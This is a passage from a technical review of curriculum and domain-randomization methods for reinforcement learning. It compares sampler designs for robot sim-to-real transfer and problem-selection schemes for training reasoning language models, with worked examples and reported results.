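The paper didn't test active domain randomization, whose discriminator seems poorly suited to this problem. A mouse that always runs to the corner moves the same way wherever the cheese is, so a discriminator given only its movements couldn't distinguish the rare mazes from the others. A discriminator also given the cheese's position could easily tell them apart, but it would keep rewarding the sampler for the rare mazes after the mouse had learned to get the cheese.

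## Widening the parameter range as the agent improves

Other samplers start with environments that the agent can already solve and add variety as fast as the agent can cope with it. Unlike an adversarial teacher, they favour environments where the agent has a high return or success rate. With only that objective, the sampler would settle on a few easy environments, so each method also needs an incentive to widen the range, such as a reward for entropy or a penalty for straying from a wide target distribution.

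Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −E[ log p(ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

The entropy of a uniform distribution of width w is log w. If the lander's engine strength varies only from 12.5 to 13.5, the entropy is 0, and if it varies from 8 to 20, the entropy is log 12, or 2.48. Within fixed limits, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. A sampler that maximizes entropy therefore ends up sampling uniformly if the agent can handle the whole range, and differs from the baseline only in the distributions it uses earlier in training.

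### Testing the edges of the range

Automatic domain randomization gives each parameter its own range. For their robot hand, Akkaya and colleagues started every range at zero width, at a value calibrated on the real hand. The ranges then change as follows:

1. In some episodes, the sampler picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the other parameters from their own ranges.
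2. The agent's result goes into a buffer, a list that belongs to that one boundary.
3. Once the buffer holds m results, the algorithm averages them and empties the buffer.
4. If the average is at or above a high threshold, the boundary moves outward by a fixed step Δ. If it is at or below a low threshold, the boundary moves inward by Δ. Otherwise it stays put.

In the remaining episodes, the sampler draws every parameter from its current range. The agent learns from both kinds of episode.

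Suppose the lander's range is now 11 to 15, with m = 4, Δ = 0.5 and thresholds of 200 and 100. Four landings at strength 11 return 230, 190, 215 and 205. Their average is 210, which is above 200, so the lower boundary moves to 10.5. If the next four landings, at 10.5, average 150, the boundary stays there. If they average 90, it moves back to 11.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) object in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* that these tests use data inefficiently, because each result can help to move only one boundary. With 17 parameters there are 34 boundaries. If each needs ten results and half of all episodes are tests, as in the original implementation, moving every boundary once takes 680 episodes. The tests also make the agent practise unusually often at the extremes, so they favour hard environments, but only those at the edge of what the agent can already do.

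### The robot hand

Akkaya and colleagues compared the method with hand-set ranges on the block-turning task from OpenAI's 2018 work. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 target orientations. They tested each policy in 500 simulated trials, all using the hand-set ranges, and 10 trials on the real hand.

| Training ranges | Days of training | Mean targets in simulation | Mean targets on the real hand |
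|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 13.8 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in the run | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, later | 4.4 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after equal time | 13.8 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run, with more computing power | not given | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After equal training time, the two methods did about equally well in simulation, but the automatic one reached five times as many targets on the real hand. By then, its ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide per parameter, judging by the reported entropies.

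The hand-set ranges were at a disadvantage, however, because they dated from 2018 and the team had since changed both the hand and the simulator without retuning them. A policy trained with these ranges averaged 18.8 targets in 2018 but only 4.0 on the new setup. The comparison therefore shows that hand-set ranges can go out of date, which is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that automatic ranges work better than freshly tuned ones. Each row also comes from a single policy, so luck in training could account for part of the difference.

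Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening matters or only the final width. They took the ranges from four stages of the automatic run, held each set fixed, and trained policies on them from scratch. All of these policies improved more slowly in simulation than one trained with growing ranges, and wider fixed ranges led to slower progress.

Akkaya and colleagues also hypothesize that wide ranges help on a real robot because a network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every environment if there are enough of them, so a policy with memory has to learn to work out the current physics and adjust. The gains were much smaller for the vision network that estimates the block's position, which has nothing to adapt to over time. On real images, automatic ranges reduced its average error from 8.5 to 7.9 millimetres.

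### Pulling toward a wide target

Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, start from a deliberately excessive range that includes impossible environments. Their method, LSDR, looks for the part of it that is worth training on. With u for the uniform distribution over the whole range and p_φ for the sampler, it maximizes

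E_u[ J(θ, ξ) log p_φ(ξ) ] − c · KL( u ‖ p_φ )

The first term rewards the sampler for giving high probability to environments with high returns. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The KL term penalizes the sampler for neglecting any part of the range, and the constant c sets the size of the penalty.

Apart from a constant, the two terms combine into E_u[ (J + c) log p_φ ]. For a fixed policy, the best sampler therefore draws each environment in proportion to J + c where J + c is positive, and with probability close to zero where it is negative. Mozifian and colleagues rescale returns so that the average is about 0. With c = 0.5, an environment with a rescaled return of 1 gets three times as many episodes as one with a return of 0, and one with a return of −1 gets almost none.

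When they varied one parameter at a time, they divided its range into 100 bins, gave all bins equal probability at first, and let the method drop the unsolvable ones. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the torso size initially ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, including physically meaningless negative values. The sampler narrowed this to about 0.0015 to 0.09, close to the range in which agents trained from scratch could learn to hop. Seven repetitions gave nearly the same limits. But the final range for the hopper's friction still ran from −3 to 3, so a high return doesn't guarantee that an environment is realistic.

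An early version of LSDR estimated the first term from environments the sampler had chosen, and the distribution collapsed because the sampler stopped getting information about environments it rarely drew. Mozifian and colleagues fixed this by running extra episodes across the whole range. They also combined LSDR with EPOpt, which trains only on the worst 10% of episodes. With this combination, the hopper reached returns above 3,000 in about half the training that uniform sampling needed, and the upper limit on torso size rose to about 0.14. Training on the worst cases thus offset some of the sampler's bias toward easy environments.

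The policies in these experiments received the environment parameters as input, and all tests were in simulation. On a real robot, these parameters would have to be measured or estimated.

### Maximizing entropy subject to a success rate

Tiboni and colleagues make entropy the objective and success a condition. Their method, DORAEMON, updates the sampler from p_old to p_new by solving

maximize H(p_new), subject to success rate ≥ α and KL( p_new ‖ p_old ) ≤ ε

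The designer defines success, for example as a return above some threshold or a box ending up near its target. The second condition limits how far the distribution can change in one update. If success falls below α, the method searches for an easier distribution within the same limit before widening again.

DORAEMON needs no extra episodes to estimate the success rate under a new distribution, because it reweights the ones the agent has just trained on. Suppose the agent succeeded in three of its last four episodes, a rate of 0.75. A proposed distribution would make the first two environments 0.8 times as likely as before and the last two 1.2 times as likely. If the failure was in the last episode, the estimated success rate is

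(0.8 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.70

Every episode contributes to the estimate, and one update can change the distribution of every parameter.

The sampler draws each parameter from a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and has a shape set by two numbers. In the simulated benchmarks it starts as Beta(100, 100), a narrow peak in the middle of the range with a standard deviation of 3.5% of the range's width. Lowering both numbers flattens the peak, and Beta(1, 1) is uniform. The designer still has to set the limits of the range, but they can be wide.

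Tiboni and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout, which requires a 50% success rate averaged over all environments. The learnability score is also highest at 50% success, but it is calculated for each environment separately. An agent that always succeeds in half of the environments and always fails in the other half meets the α = 0.5 condition, even though every environment has a learnability of zero. On three simulated robots, α = 0.9 led to worse results over the full range because it kept the training distribution too narrow.

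DORAEMON did better than uniform sampling over the full range in six simulated tasks that varied 2 to 13 parameters, with ten training runs per method. It did better even when its own distribution eventually became uniform. As in the fixed-range experiment on the robot hand, growing the range helped regardless of its final width.

### Pushing a box with 17 unknowns

The most demanding test had a robot arm push a box whose centre of mass was off to one side by an unknown amount. The training range covered 17 parameters: the box's mass and centre of mass, the friction of the table, and the damping and friction of each of the arm's seven joints. A push succeeded if the box ended within 3 centimetres of its target. Tiboni and colleagues trained ten policies per method and tried each on three real setups, for a total of 30 real attempts per method.

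| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Final distance on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.06% | 13.33% | 8.1 cm |
| Uniform over fixed ranges | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30.45% | 26.67% | 4.2 cm |
| LSDR | 37.77% | 46.67% | 7.4 cm |
| DORAEMON | 66.57% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

Uniform sampling was worse than no randomization. Stiff joints make it hard for an untrained arm to move the box and earn reward, and the ranges contained mostly stiff joints. Joint friction varied from 0.03 to 3, so only one uniform draw in 11 falls below 0.3, and all seven joints fall below it in about one episode in 19 million. Sampling friction on a logarithmic scale, as Peng and colleagues did for joint damping, would raise that to one episode in 128, so some of the failure may come from the choice of scale. The three learned samplers also had an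 easier start, because Tiboni and colleagues centred their initial distributions on joint friction and damping of only 0.1.

All the learned samplers had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the differences among them. DORAEMON's lead is large in simulation, but on the robot it succeeded 18 times out of 30 and LSDR 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DORAEMON's lead over automatic domain randomization, which succeeded 8 times, is more convincing.

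Tiboni and colleagues attribute automatic domain randomization's weaker results to ranges that grew too slowly, and LSDR's to the difficulty of estimating average performance across 17 dimensions. LSDR used many extra episodes even in the simulated benchmarks, where they gave it 20 per parameter for each update, or 260 for a walker with 13 parameters.

### The shape of the solvable region

Suppose the lander's mass varies as well as its engine strength, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and landing is possible only if the mass is no greater than the strength. The solvable environments then form a triangle that fills half of the square of possible settings.

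Automatic domain randomization gives each parameter a separate range, so it can only describe a rectangle. Any rectangle has to leave out some solvable environments or include impossible ones. The largest one that fits inside the triangle, with strengths from 0.5 to 1 and masses from 0 to 0.5, covers half of it. DORAEMON's separate Beta distributions can put more weight on strong engines and low masses, but they can't make the permitted mass depend on the engine. With α = 0.5 and an agent that lands whenever landing is possible, DORAEMON could widen the distributions to the full square, and half of the episodes would be impossible.

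*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces these simple distributions with a normalizing flow. A flow is a neural network that turns simple random noise into parameter settings through a series of reversible steps. Because each step is reversible, the program can compute the exact probability density of any setting by tracking how much the network stretches the space around it. For example, if a step doubles distances along one dimension, the density halves.

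| Method | Distribution it learns | Solvable regions it can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomization | Separate uniform ranges | A box |
| LSDR, one parameter | 100 bins | Any shape, including gaps |
| LSDR, several parameters | A Gaussian | One oval cloud, which may be tilted |
| DORAEMON | Separate Beta distributions | A box, with more weight toward one side if needed |
| GoFlow | A normalizing flow | Curved or separate regions, with dependence between parameters |

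LSDR's Gaussian can tilt to follow the edge of the triangle, but it covers a range unevenly. When fitted to a range that is solvable throughout, it samples the ends at only 22% of the rate at the centre. DORAEMON isn't limited to Beta distributions, and Tiboni and colleagues also tried it with Gaussians. However, Curtis and colleagues argue that DORAEMON's constrained optimization is hard to adapt to a neural sampler.

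GoFlow, the method of Curtis and colleagues, puts everything into one objective:

E_p[ J(θ, ξ) ] + c · H(p) − β · KL( p_old ‖ p )

The constant c sets the reward for variety, and β sets the penalty for abrupt change. Without that penalty and for a fixed policy, the best distribution is proportional to exp( J/c ). If a solvable environment returns 1, an impossible one returns 0, and c = 0.5, the solvable one gets about 7.4 times as many episodes. Raising c to 2 reduces this to 1.6. GoFlow thus samples environments with higher returns more often, even among those the agent can solve, whereas DORAEMON treats all successes alike. Like LSDR, GoFlow runs extra episodes across the whole range so that it still collects data from regions it seldom samples.

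### GoFlow's results

Curtis and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the full parameter range in which the trained policy's return exceeds a threshold. They deliberately made the ranges very wide and averaged coverage over five training runs.

| Task (parameters varied) | Uniform | Automatic | LSDR | DORAEMON | GoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (3) | 6.0% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 1.5% | 13.8% |
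| Ant (1) | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Quadcopter (1) | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Quadruped (5) | 1.2% | 7.0% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 27.5% |
| Humanoid (4) | 19.5% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Gear insertion (3) | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

GoFlow has the highest average on every task, though its lead over uniform sampling on the humanoid is smaller than the combined standard error. The low percentages may partly reflect environments that no policy could solve, since the solvable share of each range is unknown.

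The starting point is a more likely cause than the flow's flexible shape. The shape can't be the whole explanation, because the ant and the quadcopter vary only in mass and so have no dependencies between parameters to learn. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the centre of the range is infeasible in some of their tasks, which violates an assumption of the earlier methods. A range that grows outward only after success will not grow if it starts where the agent can't succeed. GoFlow tests environments across the whole range from the beginning, so it can find a solvable region anywhere in it. Automatic domain randomization might have done much better from a known solvable setting, where Akkaya and colleagues meant it to start.

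High coverage also came with poor results in the worst environments on some tasks. Curtis and colleagues measured conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 10% of returns, and GoFlow scored lower than uniform sampling on three of the six tasks. On the humanoid, GoFlow scored 377 and uniform sampling scored 657. A designer who cares about the worst case might therefore prefer uniform sampling for that robot, even though GoFlow succeeds in more of the parameter range.

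In the real test, a robot arm had to fit a gear onto a shaft without exact information about its grip on the gear. GoFlow succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, uniform sampling in 6, each of the other three learned samplers in 5, and training without randomization in 3. About 30% of the time, two equally good methods would differ by at least as much as GoFlow and uniform sampling did. The uniformly trained policy's 6 successes are surprising, since its coverage in simulation was zero. The real test shifted the grip by at most 1 centimetre in one direction, while the simulation shifted it by up to 5 centimetres in each of two directions and also rotated it, so the real test covered only a small and fairly easy part of the training range.

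After training, Curtis and colleagues also used the learned distribution, together with the critic's predictions, to estimate where the insertion policy is likely to work. Before inserting a gear, the robot checks whether its range of estimates for the gear's position falls within that region. If not, it moves the camera closer for a better look.

### A case where hand-tuned ranges did as well

*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni, 2025) applied DORAEMON to a simulated high-power laser. The agent adjusts the phase of the light to make each pulse as short as possible, which also makes it as intense as possible. The uncertain parameter is the B-integral, which describes distortions during amplification. Specialists put it at about 2 for this laser, so the hand-tuned baseline drew it uniformly from 1.5 to 2.5. DORAEMON could widen its distribution to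 cover 1 to 3.5. Both used the same learning algorithm for 200,000 steps.

| B-integral in the test | Peak intensity, hand-tuned uniform | Peak intensity, DORAEMON | Successes in 10, hand-tuned uniform | Successes in 10, DORAEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 88.7% | 86.0% | 10 | 9 |
| 2.08 | 86.1% | 85.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 2.87 | 79.3% | 79.3% | 2 | 4 |

Intensity is a percentage of the theoretical maximum, and an episode in this test succeeded if its intensity reached 80%. Neither method is clearly better. DORAEMON had two more successes at 2.87, which is outside the hand-tuned range, but ten episodes provide only weak evidence. DORAEMON's first author is also one of this paper's three authors, so a bias against the method is unlikely.

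On the laser task, DORAEMON's distribution became uniform over the full permitted range after about 4 of its 20 updates. The agent could apparently handle all of it almost from the start, so widening the range gradually probably helped little. DORAEMON's practical advantage was that it required only generous limits on the B-integral, not a close estimate. The box-pushing task, by contrast, had 17 parameters, and agents trained on the full range from the beginning learned nothing.

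### The missing comparison with active domain randomization

Neither Tiboni and colleagues nor Curtis and colleagues tested active domain randomization, although both papers cite it. Tiboni and colleagues object that it needs a reference range, and Curtis and colleagues object that adversarial methods of this kind usually assume every environment is solvable. These objections make it reasonable to expect that the method would do badly on their tasks, but no results confirm this.

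The lander and box-pushing results suggest that active domain randomization and a gradually widening range would each struggle on the other's task. Active domain randomization sampled almost uniformly for a long stretch at the start of its lander run. The box-pushing arm learned nothing from uniform sampling, so a similar start would probably waste most of its run. On the lander, concentrating on weak engines helped. A range that grows outward from the default strength would reach those engines late, and then sample them no more often than strong ones.

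### What robot builders use in 2026

Recent robot systems tend to use simple rules that make training harder after success. *ADEPT*, described earlier, uses automatic domain randomization. Gupta, Shi and Yuan (2026), in *LUCID*, train a robot hand in 20,480 simulations at once with an even simpler scheme. Each simulation has a difficulty level dᵢ from 0 to 10, which rises when the hand completes its movement and falls when it doesn't. The average over all N simulations gives one number between 0 and 1:

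ρ = ( 1 / 10N ) Σᵢ dᵢ

As ρ increases, gravity rises from near zero to its full value, random pushes on the object get stronger, and the permitted position error shrinks from 7 to 4 centimetres. If the average level is 6, ρ is 0.6 and the permitted error is 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 5.2 centimetres. Other properties, such as the object's size, come from fixed ranges throughout. With a single number, the engineers can't tell whether the hand handles pushes well but gravity badly, though they also don't have to test each parameter separately. They still choose the easiest and hardest settings, and the hand's success rate determines only how fast training moves between them.

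In *TransCurriculum*, Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) widen the ranges of several parameters together for a four-legged robot. They divide the combinations of commanded speed, terrain, friction and payload into 4,000 bins and start with low speeds. When the robot follows its commands well enough in one bin, the sampler gives more weight to that bin and its neighbours. A neural network predicts the reward in each bin from past results in similar bins, and bins with higher predictions gain weight faster. The robot therefore trains on fast runs over slippery floors only after it has succeeded at a similar task. Separate ranges for speed and friction can't ensure this. Mishra and colleagues report that performance dropped by 18% between simulation and the real robot, compared with 27% for a curriculum over speed commands alone.

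Engineers still measure the real robot. Gupta and colleagues fit the stiffness, damping and friction of the simulated joints to recordings from the real arm and hand, then randomize around the fitted values. In *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026) trained robot hands to use scissors and a screwdriver. They conclude that success outside simulation takes careful measurement of this kind as well as suitable randomization and curricula. They explain that small errors in friction or shape add up quickly when a task depends on constant contact between hand and tool.

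## Choosing training problems for language models by success rate

Developers of reasoning models face much the same choice as robot builders. They train a language model by reinforcement learning on a pool of problems, often tens of thousands of mathematics or programming questions whose answers a program can check. Each problem corresponds to an environment, and each answer to an episode. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected return is again a success rate, p. Generating the answers takes most of the computation in training, and with the most common type of algorithm, the model learns nothing from many of them.

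### When all the answers earn the same reward

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, does without a critic. The model answers the same problem G times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the group's mean reward r̄:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets 2.47 and each wrong answer gets −0.35. If all eight rewards are equal, there is nothing to compare, every A is zero, and the problem teaches the model nothing. Such a zero-variance group occurs with probability

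p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8, the chance that all attempts at a problem get the same reward is 0.8% if the model solves it half the time, 43% at p = 0.9 and 66% at p = 0.05. If the model never solves a problem, its attempts always get the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal. The hardest problems are therefore among the least useful. This differs from landing with the lander's weakest engines, where one crash can still get a higher reward than another.

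In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) measured the waste on 37,970 mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Given eight attempts at each problem, the untrained model failed every attempt on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded every time on 17.1%. Generating more answers per problem reduces the waste only slowly. Under uniform sampling, the share of groups with zero variance was 62% with 4 answers each, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

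Mixed groups differ in value too. If k of the G answers are correct, the sizes of the Aᵢ add up to

2√(G(G − 1)) · √(k(G − k)) / G

which is 4.9 for one correct answer in eight and 7.5 for four. The factor √(k(G − k))/G, which Koyluoglu calls the reward spread, is the square root of learnability as measured in that group. Averaged over all possible outcomes with eight answers, a problem at p = 0.05 contributes about a quarter as much to the update as one at p = 0.5.

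A direct test also favoured intermediate difficulty, which matters because a large update is not necessarily useful. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one model only on problems it currently solved more than 25% and up to 75% of the time, another only on harder problems and a third only on easier ones. The first model improved most, and the other two did substantially worse than a model trained on all the problems.

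### Before training, after generating, or in between

The simplest remedy is to filter the pool once, before training. The model tries every problem several times, and the developer removes those it always or never solves. This adds no computation to each training step, but as the model improves, problems that were useful at the start become too easy, and some of the discarded ones would have become solvable.

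*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that selects problems after generating answers to them. It answers more problems than it needs, drops every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The selection always reflects the model's current ability, but the system has to generate answers that it then discards. The paper argues that this need not slow training, because the system spends most of its generation time waiting for the longest answers anyway. In Koyluoglu's setup, however, a DAPO run took 7.8 hours, compared with 4.4 to 4.8 hours for methods that discard nothing.

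*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's fixed group size systematically discards hard problems. At a success rate of p = 0.05, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with 19% of groups of 32. The paper's method therefore generates more answers for harder problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's selection but strengthens the update from the rare correct answers to hard problems.

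A third option is to predict which problems will give mixed results before generating any answers, but this is hard to do accurately. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing ways to estimate a problem's current failure rate during training. All were wrong by more than 0.25 on average, and the errors grew after roughly 40 training steps. For comparison, two fresh measurements of the same model differed by about 0.17. The paper's own estimator reuses old answers but gives more weight to those the current model would be likely to produce, much as DORAEMON reweights old episodes.

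Better estimates made training faster, but the final results differed little. On 500 test problems, random selection scored 67.4%, and six methods that aimed for a failure rate of one half scored between 67.9% and 69.8%, a difference of at most 12 problems from random selection.

### The Thompson-sampled curriculum

Koyluoglu's method predicts the reward spread of groups of similar problems. It treats choosing a group as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and uses Thompson sampling. The gambler draws a plausible payout for each machine from current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. Machines with uncertain payouts sometimes get a high draw, so the gambler keeps trying them.

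1. Before training, the model answers every problem eight times. The number of correct answers, from zero to eight, determines which of nine bins the problem goes into.
2. For each bin, the sampler keeps an estimate m of the reward spread that its problems now produce, and a variance v that expresses uncertainty. Every bin starts with m = 0.3 and v = 0.01.
3. The sampler draws a number from each bin's normal distribution, with mean m and variance v, and takes a random problem from the bin with the highest draw. It repeats this until it has the P problems for one training step.
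4. The model answers each problem G times, and GRPO trains on all the answers.
5. The spread z measured in each group corrects the estimate for its bin:

g = v / (v + R),  m ← m + g(z − m),  v ← (1 − g)v

6. The variance of every unused bin grows slightly, so the sampler eventually tries it again.

The constant R = 0.0356 is the typical noise in one group's measured spread. If the first group from a bin has four correct answers out of eight, then z = 0.5 and g = 0.22, so m rises from 0.30 to 0.34. If all eight answers are wrong, m falls to 0.23.

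The method uses bins because a separate estimate for each problem would rarely receive new data. In a 250-step run, the average problem comes up at most 0.21 times.

In runs of 500 steps with eight problems and eight answers per step, the sampler took 89% of its draws from problems that the untrained model had solved in three, four or five of eight attempts. These problems make up 18% of the pool. The sampler moved from easier to harder problems as the model improved. The share of draws from problems solved five times out of eight fell from 19% to 8%, while the share from those solved three times rose from 22% to 35%.

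### Results against a tuned baseline

Koyluoglu compared the curriculum with uniform sampling in ten batch configurations, each a combination of P and G with at most 128 answers per step. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, separately for each method in each configuration. The comparison took 168 runs, two per setting. The score was the average accuracy over 16 answers to each of 500 held-out problems.

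The untrained model scored 37.5%. The best configuration reached 41.6% with uniform sampling and 42.9% with the curriculum. Koyluoglu estimates that chance alone can make two settings differ by up to about 1.6 points, so this 1.3-point difference is weak evidence by itself. Averaged over all ten configurations, the curriculum led by 0.64 points with a standard error of 0.25, which is stronger evidence. It was ahead in seven configurations, and the three where it fell behind all used only four problems per step.

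In some configurations, tuning the learning rate mattered more than the choice of sampler. With four problems and four answers per step, uniform sampling scored 40.95% at one learning rate and 36.89% at twice that rate, below the untrained model's score. A researcher who tested only the higher rate could have attributed a four-point gain to a new sampler when the learning rate was responsible. The curriculum also tolerated larger updates in some cases. With eight problems and eight answers, its best learning rate was eight times that of uniform sampling.

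Koyluoglu compared further methods in that last configuration:

| Method | When it selects | Accuracy | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | No selection | 40.24% | 64 |
| Removing problems solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 | Before training | 41.22% | 64 |
| Fixed weights that favour hard but solved problems | Before training | 41.57% | 64 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | Before generating | 42.25% | 64 |
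| DAPO | After generating | 42.51% | 137 |

DAPO matched the curriculum's accuracy but generated 34,280 answers per run, about twice as many as the curriculum's 16,000. These counts leave out the initial measurement of the pool, which took 303,760 answers. The curriculum saves about 18,000 answers per run, so it would take 17 runs of this length to make up for the measurement. It makes sense for a team that trains on the same pool many times, or for much longer. The two filters that select problems before training need the same measurement.

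Such methods aim to increase learning by reducing the number of wasted groups. The curriculum removed 55% to 96% of the zero-variance groups, but across the ten configurations the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. Koyluoglu also tested SPaCe, a curriculum that favours problems with low reward. On the same 21 clusters of problems, more than half of SPaCe's groups had zero variance, compared with 23% for the Thompson-sampled curriculum, yet they scored 40.65% and 41.01% respectively.

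The variation in problem difficulty within a training step predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu increased this variation directly, accuracy rose by much less than the correlation implied, so the cause remains unclear. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, argue for variety in the types of problems. They sort problems into a tree of types according to the model's internal representations and use Thompson sampling to choose a branch at each level, so one batch can cover several types. They conclude that selecting by difficulty alone is not enough for good results on later tests.

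Other results suggest that Koyluoglu's curriculum mainly saves computing time. On a model with 4 billion parameters, uniform sampling with 64 problems per step reached the same accuracy as the curriculum with eight, but used eight times as many answers. When both methods used 64 problems per step, they reached the same accuracy, though each had only one run. The gain on the smaller model also depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of weights added to the model and the only part trained. Doubling the adapter's size reduced the curriculum's lead from 2.0 points to 0.5.

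The problem largely disappears when rewards allow partial credit. Koyluoglu trained a research agent whose reports earned credit for each criterion they met, and only 1.1% of its groups had zero variance in reward. The curriculum reached about the same final score as uniform sampling with 45% as many answers, but did not exceed it.

### Teachers that write problems

Selecting problems from a fixed pool stops working when the model has solved all of them. Some systems therefore train a language model to write new problems and reward it according to how another model or a copy of itself does on them.

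In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves coding tasks, and the system checks the answers by running code. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, except that the reward is zero if the solver never succeeds. Without this exception, the reward would be the low-return score, and the proposer could maximize it by writing impossible tasks. The highest reward instead goes to tasks the solver almost never solves, at least if the system knows p exactly.

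With a limited number of attempts, the ideal task is easier. If the reward depends on n attempts, the proposer earns on average

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term is the expected reward lost when the solver fails every attempt at a solvable task. For n = 8, the expected reward is 0.29 at p = 0.05, peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26, and falls to 0.50 at p = 0.5. The proposer therefore gets the highest expected reward for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which are somewhat harder than the tasks with the highest learnability.

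R-Zero, another 2025 system, has a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, with no answer key. The solver's most common answer stands in for the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the challenger's reward as

1 − 2 |u − 1/2|

where u is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The reward is 1 when half of them agree, 0.5 when three quarters do, and 0 when all do.

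The solver's answers can all agree and still be wrong. If it makes the same mistake every time, u is 1 and the challenger gets no reward for exposing it. A badly worded question with two plausible readings may split the answers evenly and earn the full reward, as would a question on which the solver guesses between two options. *Absolute Zero* avoids this by running code, which limits it to tasks that a program can check. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes the related objection that the solver's uncertainty does not indicate whether a problem would teach the skill the designer wants (in that paper, tool use). *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead proposes rewarding the challenger when several solvers disagree with each other. That could expose one solver's consistent mistakes, though an ambiguous question would presumably make the solvers disagree too.

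### Problems the model can't solve yet

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, found evidence that dropping problems on which a model gets no correct answers can hurt training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call software tools. In each pass through the data, their method selects examples near the current average difficulty and adds the hardest 30% of the examples above that band. Without these hard examples, accuracy on the third level of API-Bank, a tool-use test, fell from 62.60% to 43.51%, close to the model's 44.27% before training.

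Accuracy over the whole test was highest when hard examples made up 30% of the mixture, and training only on examples of above-average difficulty did worse. Training on all examples in every pass, including the hard ones, gave 41.98% on the third level, so the mixture apparently matters more than the mere presence of hard examples.

The size of the drop calls for some caution, because the full method may have had an unusually good run. Every other change for which Liu and colleagues report third-level results also brought accuracy down to between 35% and 47%, including a change in the initial difficulty estimates. The small size of the test doesn't explain the drop, since the percentages fit a test of 131 questions and the difference is about 25 questions. The method also gave partial rewards, with 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for the right values. A model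 that never made a fully correct call could therefore still earn different rewards for different attempts and learn from them, which it couldn't do with rewards of only 0 and 1.

When rewards are all or nothing, outside help can give a model its first success on a problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) begin each round by letting the model try every problem up to 256 times. They then pick ten problems that the model solves only after about 32 attempts and ten that are just too hard for it, and briefly train it on a stronger model's worked solutions to all 20. Next, they train it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough that it can now sometimes solve. They ran three rounds on each of five models.

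The share of test problems that a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and 226 of these became solvable.

Part of this movement is chance, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% probability of producing no success in 256 attempts. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so 38 problems moved the other way. Chance and forgetting could explain a change of 38 problems, but hardly one of 226. The main comparison changes the choice of problems and adds the worked solutions at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Koyluoglu's experiments suggest that selection alone does little to help a model solve new problems. Models trained with uniform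 sampling or the Thompson-sampled curriculum solved few problems that the untrained model couldn't, and the curriculum's advantage came from solving familiar problems more reliably.

Some problems do become solvable without help. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the questions went from producing no signal to producing some during training. This is a reason to retest neglected bins occasionally instead of deleting them.

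### A theorem about training on mistakes

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, prove that concentrating on failures can greatly reduce the cost of training. Their method adapts boosting, an established way to combine many mediocre classifiers into a good one. It works in rounds:

1. Train a first model to about 75% accuracy.
2. Check which problems the models trained so far get wrong.
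3. Train a new model to about 75% accuracy on a selection weighted toward those problems.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then answer each problem by a vote among all the models.

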